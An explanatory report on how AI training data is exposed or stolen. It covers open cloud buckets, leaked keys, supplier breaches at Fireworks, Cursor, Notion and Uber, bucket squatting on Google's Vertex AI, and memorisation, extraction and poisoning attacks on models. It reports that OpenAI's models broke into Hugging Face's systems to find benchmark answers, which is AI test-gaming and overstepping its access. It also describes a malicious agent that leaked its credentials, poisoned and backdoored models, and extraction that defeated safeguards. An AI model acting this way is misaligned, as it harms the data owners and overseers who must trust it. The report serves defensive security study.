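A stranger can read a bucket if its settings let anyone in or if the stranger has a working credential for it. News reports call both a "leak" or a "breach", often without distinguishing between exposure, access and theft. Exposure means a stranger could have opened the files, access means someone did, and theft means someone copied them without permission. In most of the cases below, the exposure is certain, but the only people known to have opened the files were the researchers who reported it.

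### How a bucket becomes public

Owners sometimes open a bucket for a good reason without checking what else the change affects. In 2024 WotNot, a chatbot company, left 346,000 files open to strangers, including passports and medical records. WotNot said it had changed the bucket's policies for one specific use and failed to check properly who could then get in, according to Bitdefender's *AI chatbot startup WotNot leaks 346,000 files, including passports and medical records*. Cybernews, a news site whose researchers reported the problem, first contacted WotNot on 9 September, and the company took more than two months to close the bucket.

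A bucket's public setting normally also covers files added later, even years later. Suppose the lender makes a bucket public to share 50 invented conversations with a university. If an engineer later saves the 100,000 real transcripts there, those become public too. The engineer hasn't changed any access settings, so nothing prompts them to think about access. Buckets can inherit permissions from their account or project in the same way.

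Restricting storage to "authenticated" users can protect data less than it sounds. Many app makers store user data in Firebase, a Google development platform. 404 Media reports that Firebase by default makes it easy for anyone to become an authenticated user, and that in many apps such a user can open the storage. In one of these apps, Chat & Ask AI, an independent researcher could reach 300 million messages from more than 25 million users. The researcher extracted a sample of a million messages from 60,000 users and made the flaw public. Hackread's *Firebase Misconfiguration Exposes 300M Messages From Chat & Ask AI Users* points out that it is hard to establish afterwards whether anyone else copied the data.

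A sharing link can expose storage without any change to the storage settings. In Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, these links contain a shared access signature (SAS) token, a signed permission that Azure accepts from anyone who has the link. The person who creates the link chooses which files it covers, what its holder may do with them, and when it expires. Careless choices on all three give the holder permanent control of a whole storage account.

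### The link that Microsoft's researchers published

In July 2020 Microsoft's AI researchers put one of these links on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, so that others could download image-recognition models. The link covered the entire storage account instead of just the models. In June 2023 the cloud security company Wiz followed it and found 38 terabytes of private data. Wiz's *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers* lists backups of two employees' computers, which held passwords, secret keys and more than 30,000 internal Teams messages from 359 employees.

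Fortune (2023) reported that Microsoft said the link exposed no customer data and put no other internal services at risk. The personal data belonged to Microsoft's own staff. But Wiz told The Stack that even a small portion of the files contained credentials for several other services, including private keys to Azure storage accounts. A thief with such keys could look for more data elsewhere if the keys still worked.

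Anyone with the link could read, overwrite or delete files in the account. Wiz was most concerned about the models, because their file format can contain code that runs when a program loads them. An attacker could have replaced a model with a file that ran malicious software on the computer of everyone who downloaded it from a Microsoft page.

That would have been a software attack, which doesn't require the model to learn anything. Write permission would also have let an attacker replace a model with a backdoored one, or add poisoned records to any training data the account held. It is unclear how much training data the account held. Wiz wrote in its summary that the researchers were publishing "open-source training data", but its detailed account describes a page that offered code and finished models.

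The researchers had set the link to expire on 5 October 2021, but on 6 October someone extended it to 2051. An administrator inspecting the account would have seen nothing wrong, because the account was still set to private. The administrator couldn't have checked a list of such links either, because the user's browser creates them and Azure keeps no record. The only way to cancel a link is to replace the key that signed it, which also disables every other link signed with that key. Microsoft cancelled this one two days after Wiz reported it.

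Wiz describes what an attacker could have done but does not identify anyone who did. Earlier visitors might have left little trace. According to Wiz, Azure keeps aggregated storage metrics for up to 93 days by default, and owners have to turn on detailed logs separately for each account. The link worked for almost three years, so the default records would cover less than a tenth of that time. Microsoft completed an internal investigation in August 2023, but without fuller logs it could not have ruled out a copy made in 2021.

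### Veritone's open databases

Veritone, an AI contractor to the US government, exposed training data and other files in two databases in 2024. Axios' *Researchers uncover servers filled with government secrets* reports that the databases held about 550 gigabytes and roughly 1.6 billion documents. They also contained employee credentials, documents tied to police body-camera videos, and data from clients such as the Department of Homeland Security. The security company UpGuard found the databases in late March, and Veritone closed them within about a week. Nobody has established how long they had been open, and Axios reports no theft.

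Veritone's exposed data was in databases rather than buckets, and the likely mistake was different from WotNot's. WotNot had changed a policy in a way that let people in. Veritone used Elasticsearch, which did not require a login by default, and had probably not turned that protection on. UpGuard's Greg Pollock warned that attackers could change exposed training data as well as read it. A database that doesn't require a login may well allow anyone to make such changes.

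### How strangers find open storage

A bucket has a web address that often includes a company or project name. A program can try thousands of likely names, such as a company's name followed by "backup" or "training", and note which addresses return a list of files. Other programs search public code for sharing links like Microsoft's. Search engines may also help people find exposed data. *Chatbots Leak Data Through Unprotected Server*, published by Today's General Counsel, reports that search engines had indexed an exposed database belonging to Vyro AI, a maker of image-generation apps, possibly months before researchers reported it.

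Searching takes so little effort that an owner should expect strangers to find an open bucket soon. These cases don't show exactly how soon. Nearly three years passed before anyone reported Microsoft's link, but a thief who found it earlier would have had good reason not to report it.

There are also ready-made indexes of open storage. Zukas (2026), in *What's Inside the World's Open Buckets*, used one to count 535,480 buckets whose contents anyone could list, holding 19.6 billion files. The buckets were on five platforms, more than two-thirds of them on AWS. The research team searched the index on 24 May 2026, but it was current only to 25 March, so some of the buckets may have closed in between.

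The team opened no files. It judged them by type and name, which makes some of the counts less alarming than they look.

| Files counted | Number | Why some may be harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Credential and key files | 685,047 | The group includes certificates, which websites show to every visitor |
| Database exports (.sql) | 985,645 | Programmers also publish empty or sample databases |
| Backups (.bak) | 733,040 | The ending can mark an old copy of almost anything |
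| Disk images | 102,005 | The group includes .iso files, a common format for free software |
| Outlook mailbox archives | 8,875 | Some may be test data |
| Names containing "secret" | 764,015 | A recipe or a novel can have the word in its title |

Zukas acknowledges that the filename counts may include false positives. The searches also stopped at one million results, so the true counts for common words such as "passport" and "invoice" are unknown. Credential and key files made up about one in 29,000 of the total.

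The publisher, Mysterium VPN, sells a privacy service. Zukas blames the exposure on companies collecting data in one central place and recommends Mysterium's distributed network in the same article, so the interpretation calls for more caution than the counts. Zukas writes that every file in the census is exposed because of a setting. That is true, but companies sometimes choose that setting on purpose, to serve website images or share open datasets. The census can't be used to separate those cases from accidents, and it doesn't count training buckets or the people whose data is in them.

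The census also misses some exposed storage. A bucket can hide its list of files but still let anyone who knows a file's address download it. An account exposed by a sharing link, as Microsoft's was, still looks private from outside. The count of 19.6 billion files is therefore neither a maximum nor a minimum for the personal data at risk, and the census does not show whether anyone downloaded the files.

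### The 302.ai exposure

302.ai gives customers access to models from several companies, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. In October 2026, Cybernews reported that the service had left 17.6 million files, or 22.72 terabytes, in a public Azure bucket. Most of the volume was images, video and audio. According to Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files* (2026), the bucket also held more than 144,000 chat logs, some with dates of birth, contact details and home addresses that users had probably typed in themselves.

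Some of the chats came from a customer-support chatbot that a sex doll manufacturer ran through 302.ai. The manufacturer's customers would have had little reason to know that 302.ai existed or that it kept their conversations.

The files were users' chats, uploads and generated media, and Tech Times UK does not describe them as training data. They could easily have become training data, because each log pairs a user's message with a reply, much as the lender's transcripts do. Since that use is only a possibility, the case is better evidence about how AI companies store conversations than about the security of training buckets.

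Cybernews found no evidence that malicious actors had accessed or downloaded the files, and the data went offline after its researchers contacted the company. But outside researchers don't normally see a bucket's access logs, so they would be unlikely to find such evidence even if it existed. Cybernews thought the exposure was probably accidental but could not be certain of the cause.

### Why a leaked key opens a private bucket

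A private bucket rejects requests without a valid credential, but it can't verify who is using the credential. A stranger with the key for the lender's training job can therefore read the same cleaned transcripts as the job. Blocking public access doesn't help, because that setting stops only anonymous requests, and the cloud provider treats the stranger's requests as coming from the training job.

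Keys leak because programmers write them into code or settings files and then share those files. Public code and web pages later become training data, with the keys still in them. A scan of training data collected from the web found 11,908 working secrets, 63% of which appeared on more than one page, according to Tech.co's *Amazon and MailChimp Login Details Found in AI Training Data*.

In *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of HuggingFace Training Data for Secrets*, Ayrey (2026) reports a much larger search by Truffle Security, which sells tools for finding leaked keys. The company searched every public dataset on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open AI datasets, and found 221,303 different credentials that still worked, spread over 6,003 datasets.

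One of them belonged to a Brazilian company in the same business as the lender. Someone had pasted code containing an AWS key into a chatbot. The conversation was later included in a public collection of a million chats, and about 18 copies of it reached Hugging Face. Keeping every bucket private would not have prevented this leak.

The scan found 3,343 working AWS keys, and 907 of them could list the buckets in their accounts. Truffle Security measured the storage without opening it and found at least 185 terabytes. It confirmed that 51.7 terabytes of this were in buckets set to block public access, but it checked those settings only for the largest accounts, so the real amount could be higher.

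The 51.7-terabyte total measures exposure with some uncertainty, because the researchers did not list or read the files inside the buckets. Permission to see a bucket's name and size is separate from permission to open its files, so some keys may not have allowed their holders to read any files. The total may also include logs and backups with no personal data, although some bucket names contained words such as "customer" and "billing".

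Ayrey's most serious claim is that a single key gave access to 393 gigabytes of personal data about an estimated 3.7% of the world's population, or around 300 million people. That is about 1,300 bytes per person, enough for a name, an address and a few other details, so the two figures are at least compatible. Ayrey promised a separate article about this key, but none appears to have come out as of early December 2026. Without it, outsiders can't tell whose data this was or whether anyone else had used the key.

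### Keys that can change datasets

Some of the leaked credentials would let a stranger alter other people's data. The scan found 237 Hugging Face tokens with write permission and 70 with administrator rights over an organisation's account. A write token lets its holder change whatever the owner can change, which may include datasets that other developers download. An attacker could find a token in one dataset and use it to plant poisoned records in another, under the name of a publisher developers trust. Truffle Security changed nothing and does not report that anyone else had.

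Keys were already leaking in November 2023, when the security company Lasso found 1,681 working Hugging Face tokens on Hugging Face and GitHub. Tokens belonging to 655 users had write permission, SecurityWeek reported. The lower count in 2026 doesn't show an improvement, because Truffle Security searched only datasets, while Lasso searched more widely.

### Keys that keep working

Many owners of leaked keys don't disable them, which would make the keys harmless. On 10 August 2026, Truffle Security retested 10,616 AWS keys that had become public over the previous four years, and 88% still worked. Its report, *768 Leaked Corporate AWS Keys Held Full Admin Rights* (2026), says that half of the working keys with a known creation date were more than five years old. The 768 keys in the title each gave full control of a company's AWS account, including every bucket in it.

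These results come from the keys the researchers had in full, about a sixth of the 64,024 they found, so the 88% may not hold for the rest. Many keys also gave access to very little. The typical account had spent three cents in the previous month, which suggests an abandoned experiment.

AWS had already noticed some of the leaks and had attached a policy to 929 of the working keys to restrict what they can do. Techzine explains that the policy reduces the risk without immediately disrupting the customer's systems, and that AWS warns the customer but leaves them to replace the key. At least 112 of these customers had not replaced their keys after three years or more. The policy still permits many damaging actions, according to The Next Web's *Researchers found 768 leaked AWS keys that still work*.

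Strangers do use some leaked keys, which the Truffle Security scans could not show. From July to November 2026, researchers at the security company Dragos sent popular AI services about two million prompts containing decoy web addresses and credentials that alerted the researchers when anyone tried them. BagheeraAltered (2026) reports in *Researchers fed AI 2 million secrets. Strangers used them* that third parties visited the addresses and used the AWS credentials. The test doesn't show how often people try keys from public datasets, because these decoys leaked through AI services. Ayrey notes that stolen keys also played a part in an attack on Hugging Face, and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) advises users to replace their access tokens as a precaution.

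## How is training data taken through cloud platforms and suppliers?

Attackers can steal training data even when its owner keeps the bucket private and its own keys secret, because other organisations often have access too. The cloud platform has to read the files to run a training job, and an outside company may store or process them. In October 2026, an attacker used a key held by a supplier, Fireworks AI, to copy records that the coding-tool company Cursor was allowed to train models on. Researchers have also found ways to reach customers' files through Google's AI platform, although they report no attacks on real customers.

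### Permissions the platform chooses

A customer can create the service account that a training job runs under and choose its permissions, or use one that the platform supplies. Google Cloud manages the accounts it supplies and calls them service agents. When Google sets their default permissions, it doesn't know which buckets each customer will use, so narrow permissions would make some jobs fail immediately. Broad permissions avoid those failures and cause no visible problem until someone steals the credential.

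*Double Agents*, by the security company Palo Alto Networks' research team, Unit 42, describes a test of these defaults on Vertex AI, Google's platform for building and running AI models. Unit 42 deployed an AI agent built to give away the credentials of its service agent, the account it ran under. With those credentials, the researchers could list and read every bucket in the customer's project, the unit in which Google Cloud groups a customer's storage and machines.

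If the lender deploys an agent to look up repayment dates and keeps its training bucket in the same project, a thief with the agent's credentials could copy all 100,000 transcripts, even though the agent doesn't need them. The bucket permissions that Unit 42 lists allow listing and reading but not writing, so the thief could not plant poisoned records.

The researchers also downloaded private Google software that Vertex AI uses to run customers' agents. Google confirmed that its controls prevent the service agent from altering this software. If a thief could have altered it, they might have compromised many companies with one stolen credential.

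The stolen token also didn't give access to a company's mail or documents. Its scopes, which determine the Google services that will accept it, included Gmail and Google Drive, but a service agent also needs permission to open the mail or documents, and by default it has none. Unit 42 still objects to the broad scopes because customers can't edit them. If an administrator later granted the missing permission, the scopes would not stop a thief from using it.

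The attacker in this test had a big advantage because the agent was malicious from the start. A real attacker would have to publish a ready-made agent and wait for a company to deploy it, or find a flaw in a legitimate one. The test also used a deployed agent rather than a training job. The same reasoning probably applies to training jobs, since they run plenty of code that their owners didn't write, but the researchers didn't test this. The test was on Google's platform, so it doesn't show whether the defaults at Amazon or Microsoft are any narrower.

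After Unit 42 reported the problem, Google revised its documentation to explain which accounts and resources Vertex AI uses. It also changed the deployment process, so the original method may no longer work. Google mainly advises customers to replace the default service agent with an account they create and restrict, which they can do only if they know about the default. This advice follows the principle of least privilege, which means giving each identity only the permissions its task needs.

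### Bucket squatting

A stranger can sometimes receive a company's files without stealing any credential. Bucket names on Google Cloud are unique across all customers, so if a program builds its bucket name by a predictable rule, someone else can work out the name and create the bucket first. Security researchers call this bucket squatting.

*Pickle in the Middle* (Hadad, 2026) described a case that Unit 42 had found in the Vertex AI software kit for Python, a package that developers install to use the platform. When a developer uploaded a finished model without choosing a bucket, the kit built a bucket name from the project's ID and region. It created a bucket with that name if none existed, and otherwise used the existing one without checking who owned it.

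An attacker who knew the project ID, which is often public, could therefore have the model uploaded to their own bucket. The victim's bucket settings would not have prevented this, because the attacker owned the receiving bucket and set its permissions. The attacker could then copy the model, or replace it before Google's service agent read it. In Hadad's test, the service agent read the model about 2.5 seconds after the upload, and an automated program replaced it in about 1.4 seconds.

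When Vertex AI loaded the model, code in the replacement file ran and sent the researchers a credential for reading other models in the same Google-managed project and listing the names of the victim's database tables. As with Microsoft's exposed storage account, an attacker could also have substituted a backdoored model, which would look more like the original and might stay in service longer.

The attack worked only if the victim had no bucket with the default name in that region, so companies using the platform for the first time were vulnerable.

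Google fixed the flaw in two steps. On 31 March 2026, it added a random part to the bucket name so that nobody could predict it. On 15 April, it added a check that the bucket belonged to the customer's own project. The check alone would have prevented the theft, but without the random part, a squatter could still have blocked uploads by taking the name first.

The software kit runs on customers' own computers, so Google can't update every copy. A company with an affected version remains at risk until it installs a newer one or chooses its own bucket for uploads.

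### Similar flaws in experiments and data imports

Google had already fixed two related flaws in the public CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) list. *CVE-2026-2473 Detail* (2026), from the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), covers a flaw in Vertex AI Experiments, which tracks training runs. *CVE-2026-1727* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute (INCIBE), covers one in Agentspace, a Google service that lets AI agents work with a company's information.

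| Flaw | Where the predictable bucket name was | Google's fix | Did customers have to act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hadad's finding | Uploads of finished models | 31 March and 15 April 2026 | Yes, by updating the software kit |
| CVE-2026-2473 | Vertex AI Experiments | Version 1.133.0 | No |
| CVE-2026-1727 | Error logs and temporary files during data imports | All versions after 12 December 2025 | No |

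The data-import flaw is the closest of these to the theft of training data. Agentspace used the predictable names while importing data from a customer's buckets and databases, so a squatter could have received some of that data in transit. It also scores higher for severity than the other numbered flaw, at 9.1 out of 10 compared with 7.7. The experiments flaw could have let an attacker steal or poison models.

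If the lender's own software made the same mistake when it uploaded transcripts for training, a squatter would get read and write permission. They could copy the names and addresses, then alter the transcripts before the training job opened them.

Google had fixed the experiments feature by version 1.133.0, but that fix did not cover uploads, and Hadad found the upload flaw in versions 1.139.0 and 1.140.0. The researchers had used a language model to search the code for places where a customer's details determined the name of a cloud resource. According to Hadad, analysis that once took days now goes much faster. Attackers can also use language models to search public code for these flaws.

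Hadad demonstrated the upload flaw in a test. Neither Hadad nor the two public entries report an attack on a real customer. But past attacks would be hard to rule out, because the attacker owns the squatted bucket's access logs and the victim sees an upload that seems to have worked.

### The dataset that attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, an intruder used a malicious dataset to get into Hugging Face's internal systems. The intruder used two methods to run code on one of the company's machines for processing datasets. One exploited a feature that let a dataset supply its own program for loading the data. The other placed text in a settings file, and the software treated that text as instructions.

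The intruder used that worker to take control of the machine it ran on, collected cloud credentials, and spread to several internal groups of machines over a weekend. Hugging Face found unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials that its services used. When it disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, it was still working out whether partners' or customers' data was involved. OpenAI later identified its own models as the attacker, and Fortune (2026) reported that the models had been searching Hugging Face's datasets for answers to a benchmark test.

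Hugging Face found no evidence that anyone had changed the public models or datasets on its site. Such changes could have affected far more people than the theft, since developers around the world train on those datasets. The company closed both routes, rebuilt the compromised machines and replaced the exposed credentials. It also tightened the rules on what may run on its machines and changed its alerts so that a serious warning reaches staff within minutes on any day of the week.

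The attack in this dataset targeted the software that read it and didn't depend on a model learning anything from the data. Such a dataset needs different checks and repairs from one that corrupts what a model learns, although people could easily call both "poisoned".

| | Dataset that attacks software | Dataset with poisoned records |
|---|---|---|
| When it takes effect | When a program opens it | After a model trains on it |
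| What the attacker gains | Control of a machine and its credentials | A change in the model's behaviour |
| Why a check may miss it | The records can be genuine, with the attack in a loading program or settings file | The files contain no malicious code, so a virus scanner finds nothing |
| Repair | Fix the software, rebuild the machine, replace its credentials | Remove the records and retrain the model |

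An attacker can also poison the data by attacking the software. The lender's cleaning program opens files partly written by strangers. If an attacker used a malicious file to take over that program, they could use the program's credential to alter the cleaned transcripts.

### Two intrusions at Fireworks

Fireworks AI, a Californian company with more than 10,000 customers, uses its own infrastructure to run open AI models, which anyone can download. On 6 October 2026, it found that someone was misusing its internal credentials. The intruder had reached keys and tokens that some customers had stored for evaluation jobs, which test how well a model performs. Fireworks at first had no evidence that the intruder had accessed customers' datasets or training data, according to *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026), a comparison of the companies' notices.

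By 9 November, Fireworks had hired Unit 42 to investigate and reported that the attacker had taken account and billing information, along with credentials, datasets and incomplete model weights from a limited number of customers. Fireworks also disclosed a second intrusion, in which it lost data through a supplier, just as its customers had. On 23 October, criminals attacked a cloud provider that hosted the company's research machines, and the next day an intruder went through that provider to reach the machines and more customer data (Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*).

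Published accounts differ on which intrusion exposed the customers' datasets. David lists the datasets with the findings about the stolen internal credentials. KIberblick's *Notion-AI-Chats beim Fireworks-Angriff erbeutet* (2026), a German report, connects them with the research machines. A customer needs to know which it was, because replacing Fireworks' internal credentials would not have stopped an intruder who came in through another company's computers.

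Fireworks also said that it had found no impact on three of its products, including its software for training models, according to Bot Mutiny's *Fireworks AI Breach Exposed Uber Driver Licenses* (2026). But Fireworks said in the same update that the attacker had reached some customers' datasets, so the finding about those three products does not show that customers' training data was safe.

Fireworks blames a group that sells stolen access to language models, a business known as LLMjacking. The victim pays for whatever the buyers use. Google's investigators have seen fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in one day, Greig reports. If Fireworks is right, the thieves may have wanted credentials more than anyone's training data. The data would still be at risk, because datasets can contain credentials too.

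### The copied bucket at Cursor

Cursor's loss is the clearest case here of theft from a training bucket. The company had set up a bucket to share data with Fireworks and had given Fireworks a read-only key. The attacker obtained the key from Fireworks and copied data from the bucket, which held records of coding sessions, mostly from 2025, from users who had not turned on Privacy Mode. According to Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident*, the company had permission to use these records for model training.

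The restrictions on the bucket limited the damage. The key was read-only, so the attacker could not use it to plant poisoned records. The bucket was also separate from Cursor's live systems and held only a selection of sessions. Fewer than 0.05% of users outside Privacy Mode had records in the exposed data.

Some of the records in this private dataset contained working credentials. Cursor says less than 0.01% of its customers had credentials exposed, but these let the attacker into several online tools that Cursor used. There the attacker found old source code, customer support emails and more credentials. Credentials left in public datasets can also give attackers access to private storage.

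On 29 October, the attacker used one of the stolen credentials to place a tampered copy of Anthropic's Claude Code in the store where Cursor users download extensions. It stayed there for about 11 hours, and up to 5,000 users may have received it. David uses "poisoned" to describe this malicious software, not a poisoned record or model. The attacker had first copied training data and then changed what users installed, without ever having write permission to the training bucket.

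Cursor says its monitoring identified the unauthorised activity, but does not say whether it detected the copying itself or only later activity. The company cancelled the key and ended Fireworks' access to its datasets. It replaced the credentials used across its internal systems and began scanning more of its code and internal data for other credentials. Where possible, it also restricted its suppliers' credentials to certain networks. Cursor last saw attacker activity on 1 November, and its defences blocked it.

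### Chats from Notion

Notion, which makes software for notes and documents, used Fireworks to run open models and to classify its customers' conversations with Notion AI. The classification supported a feature that shows customers how they use AI. The attacker took transcripts of those conversations. Notion reported in *Fireworks AI incident* (2026) that less than 1% of workspaces were affected. A workspace can belong to one person or a whole company, so that figure doesn't show how many people were affected. Notion doesn't describe the conversations as training data.

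For the vast majority of affected workspaces, the chats had no label showing who wrote them or where they came from. That makes them harder to exploit, but their contents can still identify someone. Notion advises affected customers to treat the chats as exposed and to replace any passwords or keys they typed into them.

According to KIberblick, Fireworks had promised in its contract with Notion not to keep any data, but Notion learned during its investigation that some remained. A contract can make a supplier liable for keeping data, but it doesn't ensure that the data is deleted. Notion could have limited the loss more reliably by sending less data. The lender could do the same by removing names and account numbers before giving its contractor the transcripts.

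Notion also had to act before it knew the extent of the loss. On 2 November, Fireworks told it about some stolen data, which turned out to be artificial test conversations. Notion disconnected its systems by the next morning and deleted its data at Fireworks on 4 November. Fireworks did not warn until 6 November that the attacker might have reached real customers' data, and it confirmed the final set of data two days later.

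### Driver's licences from Uber

Uber's notices give the largest known number of people affected. *Uber Breach Exposes 149,346 Driver's License Records* (CyberSec24, 2026) reports that the attacker took driver's licence images, names, home addresses, dates of birth and licence numbers belonging to 149,346 people in the United States. *Uber Data Breach Impacts 150,000 People* (Arghire, 2026) identifies them as Uber drivers. Some earlier reports gave a figure of about 7,870, but that covered only three states.

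Uber had created a cloud storage environment for a supplier to work in, and later confirmed that the supplier was Fireworks. The attacker entered with Fireworks' valid credentials, so Uber's security systems raised no alert. The credentials did not give access to any other Uber systems. It is unclear from Uber's account whether the licences were training data, but an attacker could enter a training bucket the same way if its owner had opened it to a supplier.

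Judging by the dates in David's comparison, a faster warning might have helped. Fireworks found the misuse of its credentials on 6 October, and the attacker used compromised credentials to reach Uber's data on 7 October. Fireworks told Uber on 9 October, and Uber then cut the connection. If Fireworks had told Uber on 6 October, Uber could have cancelled the credentials before anyone used them on its storage.

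Uber says it has found no misuse of the stolen data and is offering drivers free credit monitoring, according to Bureau of AI's *Hackers stole data on thousands of Uber drivers*. That finding came only about five weeks after the theft, and a licence number and date of birth remain useful for impersonation for years. A driver who falls victim to fraud in 2028 may be unable to trace it to this breach.

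### What Fireworks hasn't explained

As of mid-November, Fireworks had not disclosed how the attacker obtained its internal credentials. The attacker could have tricked an employee, found a key in shared code or exploited a flaw in the company's software, and each would require a different fix. Customers therefore couldn't judge for themselves whether Fireworks had fixed the problem that let the attacker in.

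Nobody has confirmed that a single intrusion caused the losses at Cursor, Notion and Uber. All three companies trace their incidents to Fireworks, and the dates fit, but David notes that none of the public statements establishes that the incidents are linked. The total number of people affected is also unknown. Uber counted people, Notion counted workspaces, and Cursor gave a percentage of users without the total. Fireworks has said only that a limited number of accounts were affected, but one account may hold the data of many thousands of people.

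## Can personal data leave through the trained model?

A model can sometimes reproduce passages from its training data, so someone who can only ask it questions may still obtain some of the training bucket's contents. In published tests, ordinary models have leaked long stretches of famous books but only scattered personal data. An attacker who poisons the data, or tampers with a model before someone fine-tunes it, can make the leak much worse.

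### Memorisation, extraction and membership

A model has memorised a passage if its parameters hold enough information to reproduce it. Extraction means getting the model to output the passage. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, a 2025 paper, treats memorisation as the broader idea, because researchers can also find a memorised passage by examining the model in other ways. In the usual extraction test, researchers give the model the first 50 tokens of a 100-token passage known to be in its training data and check whether it continues with exactly the other 50.

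Membership inference is a more limited attack. The attacker already has all or most of a record and tries to find out whether it was in the training data. That fact alone can be sensitive. If the lender had trained a model only on conversations about missed payments, anyone who could show that a customer's transcript was in the data would know that the customer had fallen behind on payments.

Repeated passages are at risk because each repetition trains the model further to predict them. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) summarises earlier studies, which found that extraction rises with both repetition and model size. Unusual passages are also at risk. A model can learn to predict "How can I help you today?" from thousands of similar conversations, but nothing else in the data helps it predict a random account number, so it can lower its loss on that number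 only by memorising it.

Counting repetitions is still a poor way to find the records at risk. In *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026), personal data in document headers was among the most frequent text, but the models memorised it only when the learning rate was about ten times higher. The lender should probably worry most about text that is both repeated and unusual, such as the reference number that one customer quoted in 12 complaints.

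### What researchers have extracted

In 2021, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues extracted hundreds of word-for-word training passages from a language model, some of them rare and sensitive. In 2023, Nasr and colleagues got around the safeguards of ChatGPT, a commercial product, and extracted training text from it.

Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tested four commercial models in August and September 2025 for *Extracting books from production language models* (2026). They recovered 95.8% of the first Harry Potter book from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. They had to defeat safeguards in the Claude and GPT models but not in the other two. Harry Potter was an extreme case, since most of their attempts on 11 copyrighted books recovered 10% or less.

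All four models are old by the standards of late 2026, and a bestseller appears on the web far more often than a customer's address. The study is good evidence that safeguards don't reliably stop models from outputting memorised text, but it provides little evidence about personal data.

Tests on personal data have used older open models, because researchers need to know what was in the training set. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, gave models the text that came before real email addresses and phone numbers in 32 languages. The largest model, with 13 billion parameters, completed 1.08% of the email addresses and 0.23% of the phone numbers. It probably guessed most of these, because the prompt often contained the person's name, which reveals much of an email address, or a fax number that differed from the phone number by a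 digit or two. When the researchers counted only prompts with few such hints, the success rate fell to almost zero.

*On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) reports a less comforting result. Given 5,000 nearly empty prompts, GPT-J-6B produced 374 different email addresses that appear in the Enron emails it was trained on. The prompts contained no names from which the model could have guessed the addresses. The difference may come from the data, since the same addresses recur throughout a company's email archive, while most addresses on the web appear only a few times. The lender's transcripts are more like the archive because they include returning customers.

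Training data does contain personal information that models could memorise. According to *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (2026), South Korea's privacy regulator found national ID and credit card numbers in the training data of six AI providers. Canadian regulators found sensitive information in conversations used to fine-tune GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, despite filtering and human review.

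### Telling memory from a good guess

A model can output a training passage without having memorised it. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) used an existing extraction method to make Llama 2 produce a basketball player's remark from the 2026 NBA Finals, which took place years after the model's training ended. The method can therefore appear to succeed on text the model has never seen.

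Their remedy is to run the same test on comparable passages from outside the training data. If $N$ is the number of these control passages, and $c$ of them score at least as high as the suspect passage, then

$$\hat p=\frac{1+c}{N+1}$$

A small $\hat p$ means that predictability alone would rarely produce such a high score. For example, if the lender keeps 999 transcripts out of training and a passage from the training set scores higher than all of them, $\hat p$ is 1 in 1,000.

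Comparing training passages with passages outside the training data matters most when the passages are short, as most names and account numbers are. On Wikipedia text, the 32-billion-parameter model OLMo 2 correctly continued 7.54% of training passages for 10 tokens. It also did so for 1.84% of passages it was not trained on, so about a quarter of the apparent leaks were false alarms.

Cooper and colleagues found that a probability just above $10^{-27}$ of generating a 50-token continuation from a book could be enough to show that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised it. An attacker would need about $10^{27}$ attempts to see that passage once, so a model can memorise far more than anyone could extract.

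### Poisoned records that expose other people's records

*Truth Serum* (Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues, 2022) examines whether someone who can add records to a training set can learn about records they can't read. The attacker adds data once, has no other role in the training, and then queries the finished model.

The first experiment tested membership inference on a model that classifies small photos. The attacker had a photo and wanted to know whether it was among the roughly 25,000 used for training. Without poisoning, the attack identified 7% of the training photos and wrongly flagged 0.1% of the others. With eight mislabelled copies of each target photo in the training set, it identified 59% at the same false-positive rate.

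If an attacker initially thinks there is a 1% chance that a person's record is in the training data, a positive result raises that estimate to about 41% without poisoning and about 86% with it.

The mislabelled copies turn an ordinary record into an outlier. The model becomes confident in the wrong label, so a single genuine copy with the right label makes a visible difference. For one photo of a ship, the model's confidence in the right label was almost 100% whether or not it had trained on the photo. With 16 poisoned copies in the training data, that confidence was at most 2.4% if the model hadn't trained on the genuine photo and as high as 28.5% if it had. Poisoning barely affected the photos that were already easy to identify as training data, but among the hardest 5%, the share identified rose from 0.1% to 43%. A customer's transcript can therefore be at risk even if it is unremarkable.

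The researchers also hid random six-digit numbers in about 3 million tokens of Wikipedia text and trained small language models on it. The attacker knew the words before each number and used the model's loss to rank all million possibilities. The attacker found half of the secrets within 9,018 guesses without poisoning and within 230 with it, though even 230 would be too many for a login page that locks after three. Reaching 230 required the attacker to plant 64 passages and also choose the words before the secret. Planting passages alone cut the typical number of guesses only about 3.5-fold.

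A later attack, described in Al Mamun, Doan and colleagues' *Loss Landscape Poisoning* (2026), needs fewer guesses. The attacker knows the form a secret takes, such as a named person's social security number, but not the number itself. Adding 100 poisoned records aimed at one person raised a small model's probability of giving the right nine digits from 0.3% to 44%. In larger tests, poisoned data alone recovered 86% of secrets according to the paper's introduction and up to 100% according to its results, compared with at most 15% without poisoning. Scores on ordinary benchmarks hardly changed.

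Those tests favoured the attacker, because the models trained on the data 20 times, which encourages memorisation. The attack also needs about 100 planted records for every secret. A fraudster could plausibly aim it at a few of the lender's customers, but exposing all of them would take millions of records.

Poisoning can also make membership tests perform well below random guessing, as Mangaokar, Hooda and colleagues showed in *What Really is a Member?* (2025). A customer who relied on such a test to prove that the lender had trained on their data could get the wrong answer.

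### Base models built to leak

In three other studies, the attacker publishes a tampered model and waits for someone to fine-tune it on private records. The attacker never touches the fine-tuning data.

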